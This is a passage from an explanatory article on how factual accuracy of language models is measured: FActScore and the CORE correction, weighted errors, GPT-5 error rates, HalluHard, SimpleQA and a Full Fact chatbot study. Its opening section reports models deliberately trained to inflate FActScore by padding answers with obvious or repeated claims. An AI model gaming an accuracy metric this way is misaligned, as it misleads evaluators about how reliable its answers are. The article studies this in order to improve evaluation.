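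The table shows the scores for biographies, with the same verifier throughout.

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

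Without CORE, GPT-2's text scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies, though it told the reader almost nothing. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model first has to produce at least one correct fact to repeat. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified versions got a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never did when CORE was used.

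These tests show that CORE catches bad text, but not that it scores ordinary text more accurately. It lowered Mistral's score on ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and there were no human labels to show which score was more accurate.

CORE also does little to penalize vague answers. If Brandvold's biography had "born in the early twentieth century" instead of "born in 1911", five of its six claims would be supported. The vaguer claim has a low weight, but CORE keeps it unless another claim or the obvious statements entail it. Vagueness is appropriate when a model can't reliably give the year, but a model that can do so gets no higher score for including it.

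### Should a wrong dose count more than a wrong date?

Take two answers about a drug, each with 20 claims and one error. One gives ten times the correct dose, and the other gets the year of the drug's approval wrong. Both have a precision of 95%. Giving each claim a weight $w_i$ would separate them:

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

As before, $v_i$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. If the dose has a weight of 20 and every other claim a weight of 1, the answer with the wrong dose scores 19/39, or 49%, and the other answer scores 38/39, or 97%. If the dose has a weight of 5, they score 79% and 96%. The order is the same, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on the weight someone chose for the dose.

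CORE's weights measure how surprising a claim is, not how much harm it could do, so they don't settle this. A dose of 50 mg may be no more surprising than one of 5 mg. The weights also only determine which claims to keep, and as the paper describes the method, those claims then count equally. Jiang and colleagues do let users replace the weights with their own, and suggest setting the weight of irrelevant claims to zero.

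I think a separate count of serious errors is usually better than a weighted average, because graders still have to decide which errors are serious, but not how many wrong dates equal one wrong dose. OpenAI, for example, measures the share of answers with at least one major error. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, it was 5.8%, while 0.8% of claims were incorrect, according to AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, a news report on OpenAI's system card. A reader who saw only the 0.8% could easily underestimate how often an answer contains a major error.

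### One model, error rates from 1% to 87%

Recent models make few errors on the kinds of prompt that researchers used in 2023, but no single number describes how accurate they are. The table gives results for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The first two rows come from OpenAI's own charts, the third from iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT-5 shows fewer hallucinations but still makes mistakes*, the fourth from AIGazine and the last from HalluHard.

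| Test | Claims counted as errors |
| --- | --- |
| FActScore's biography prompts, without web access | 3.7% |
| FActScore's biography prompts, with web access | 1.0% |
| OpenAI's general test, as reported for GPT-5 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI's general test, as reported for GPT-5.2 | 1.1% |
| HalluHard's legal, medical and research questions, without web access | 47% to 87% |

The third and fourth rows are the most instructive because they show the same developer and model name with different error rates, 4.5% in the older report and 1.1% in the newer one. The prompts, the grader or the model itself must have changed between the two reports. GPT-5.2's 0.8% is 82% lower than the older figure, but only 27% lower than the 1.1% from its own report.

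The precision of GPT-4o's biographies shows a similar gap between research groups. It was 90% to 95% in the test by Zhao and colleagues, but at most 79% in the one by Bouchard and colleagues. The two groups asked about different people, and only Zhao and colleagues used sources other than Wikipedia.

A fair comparison between models therefore needs the same prompts, splitting method, source and judge, and the same rules for refusals and irrelevant claims. Even then, the result applies only to that kind of prompt. Song and colleagues found with VeriScore that scores vary a lot by task.

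### HalluHard: harder questions and checked citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because older tests had become too easy. They note that even without web access, GPT-5 models get only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, a set of prompts about well-documented topics. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A language model generates a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three answers.

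The instructions require a citation for every factual claim. The judge, based on GPT-5 mini, looks up the cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For example, one model claimed that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited a real paper about it. But according to that paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time.

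For each model, the researchers checked up to five claims per answer in 100 conversations on each of the first three subjects. For programming, they counted answers with at least one invented package, import or function call. The table shows the percentages for some of the 17 configurations they tested.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming (answers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
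| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average, 30.2%. That average mixes shares of claims with shares of answers, so it's better to read the columns separately. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since this test.

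The hallucination rate also counts true claims with the wrong citation, and a model without web access has to cite papers from memory. A rate of 84% therefore doesn't mean that 84% of the claims are false. On the research questions, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 39% without web search to 7% with it, and the share that the cited source didn't support fell from 84% to 30%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the unsupported share fell only from 74% to 52%. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, although the judge could.

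Small differences in the table may be noise. In a separate comparison on legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% with low reasoning effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. The researchers conclude that more reasoning doesn't reliably help, but the differences could be partly chance. With 100 conversations, the margin of error is about 2 points if all the claims are independent and 9 points if claims in the same conversation are always right or wrong together. The true margin is probably somewhere in between.

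HalluHard tracks errors across a conversation, which tests of single answers can't do. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, and hallucination rates rose from turn to turn on the subjects that required citations. But HalluHard doesn't measure coverage. Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per answer keeps models from scoring higher by writing less. However, five random claims from an answer only estimate its precision, so a model that wrote a few safe claims would still do well.

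### Short questions and daily questions

Each question in SimpleQA has one known answer, so a model gains nothing by padding its answer or changing the subject, and refusals are easy to count. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on this benchmark. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it made almost three times as many errors.

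AA-Omniscience contains 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer.

A model can have a high rate and still make few errors. If it gets 80 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, its rate is 60%, because it answered 12 of the 20 questions it didn't get right. A model with 30 right and 28 wrong has a rate of 40%, but more than twice as many errors. GPT-5.5 was a milder case. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, it knew more than its competitors but also gave wrong answers more often and admitted ignorance less often. Short questions can't show how errors build up in a long answer, or whether the answer leaves out something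 important.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks to see how the answers changed, and graded them by hand. They judged whether an answer was accurate and up to date, showed its sources and uncertainty, stayed consistent from day to day, and treated civic questions such as voter ID in a balanced way.

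Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated rules as current, and several described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A claim-by-claim checker could easily miss that last error, because a source about England would seem to support the claim. A FActScore computed from one answer per prompt also couldn't show whether a model gets the same question wrong one day and right the next. We can't infer much from 22 questions about how often chatbots make such mistakes in general.
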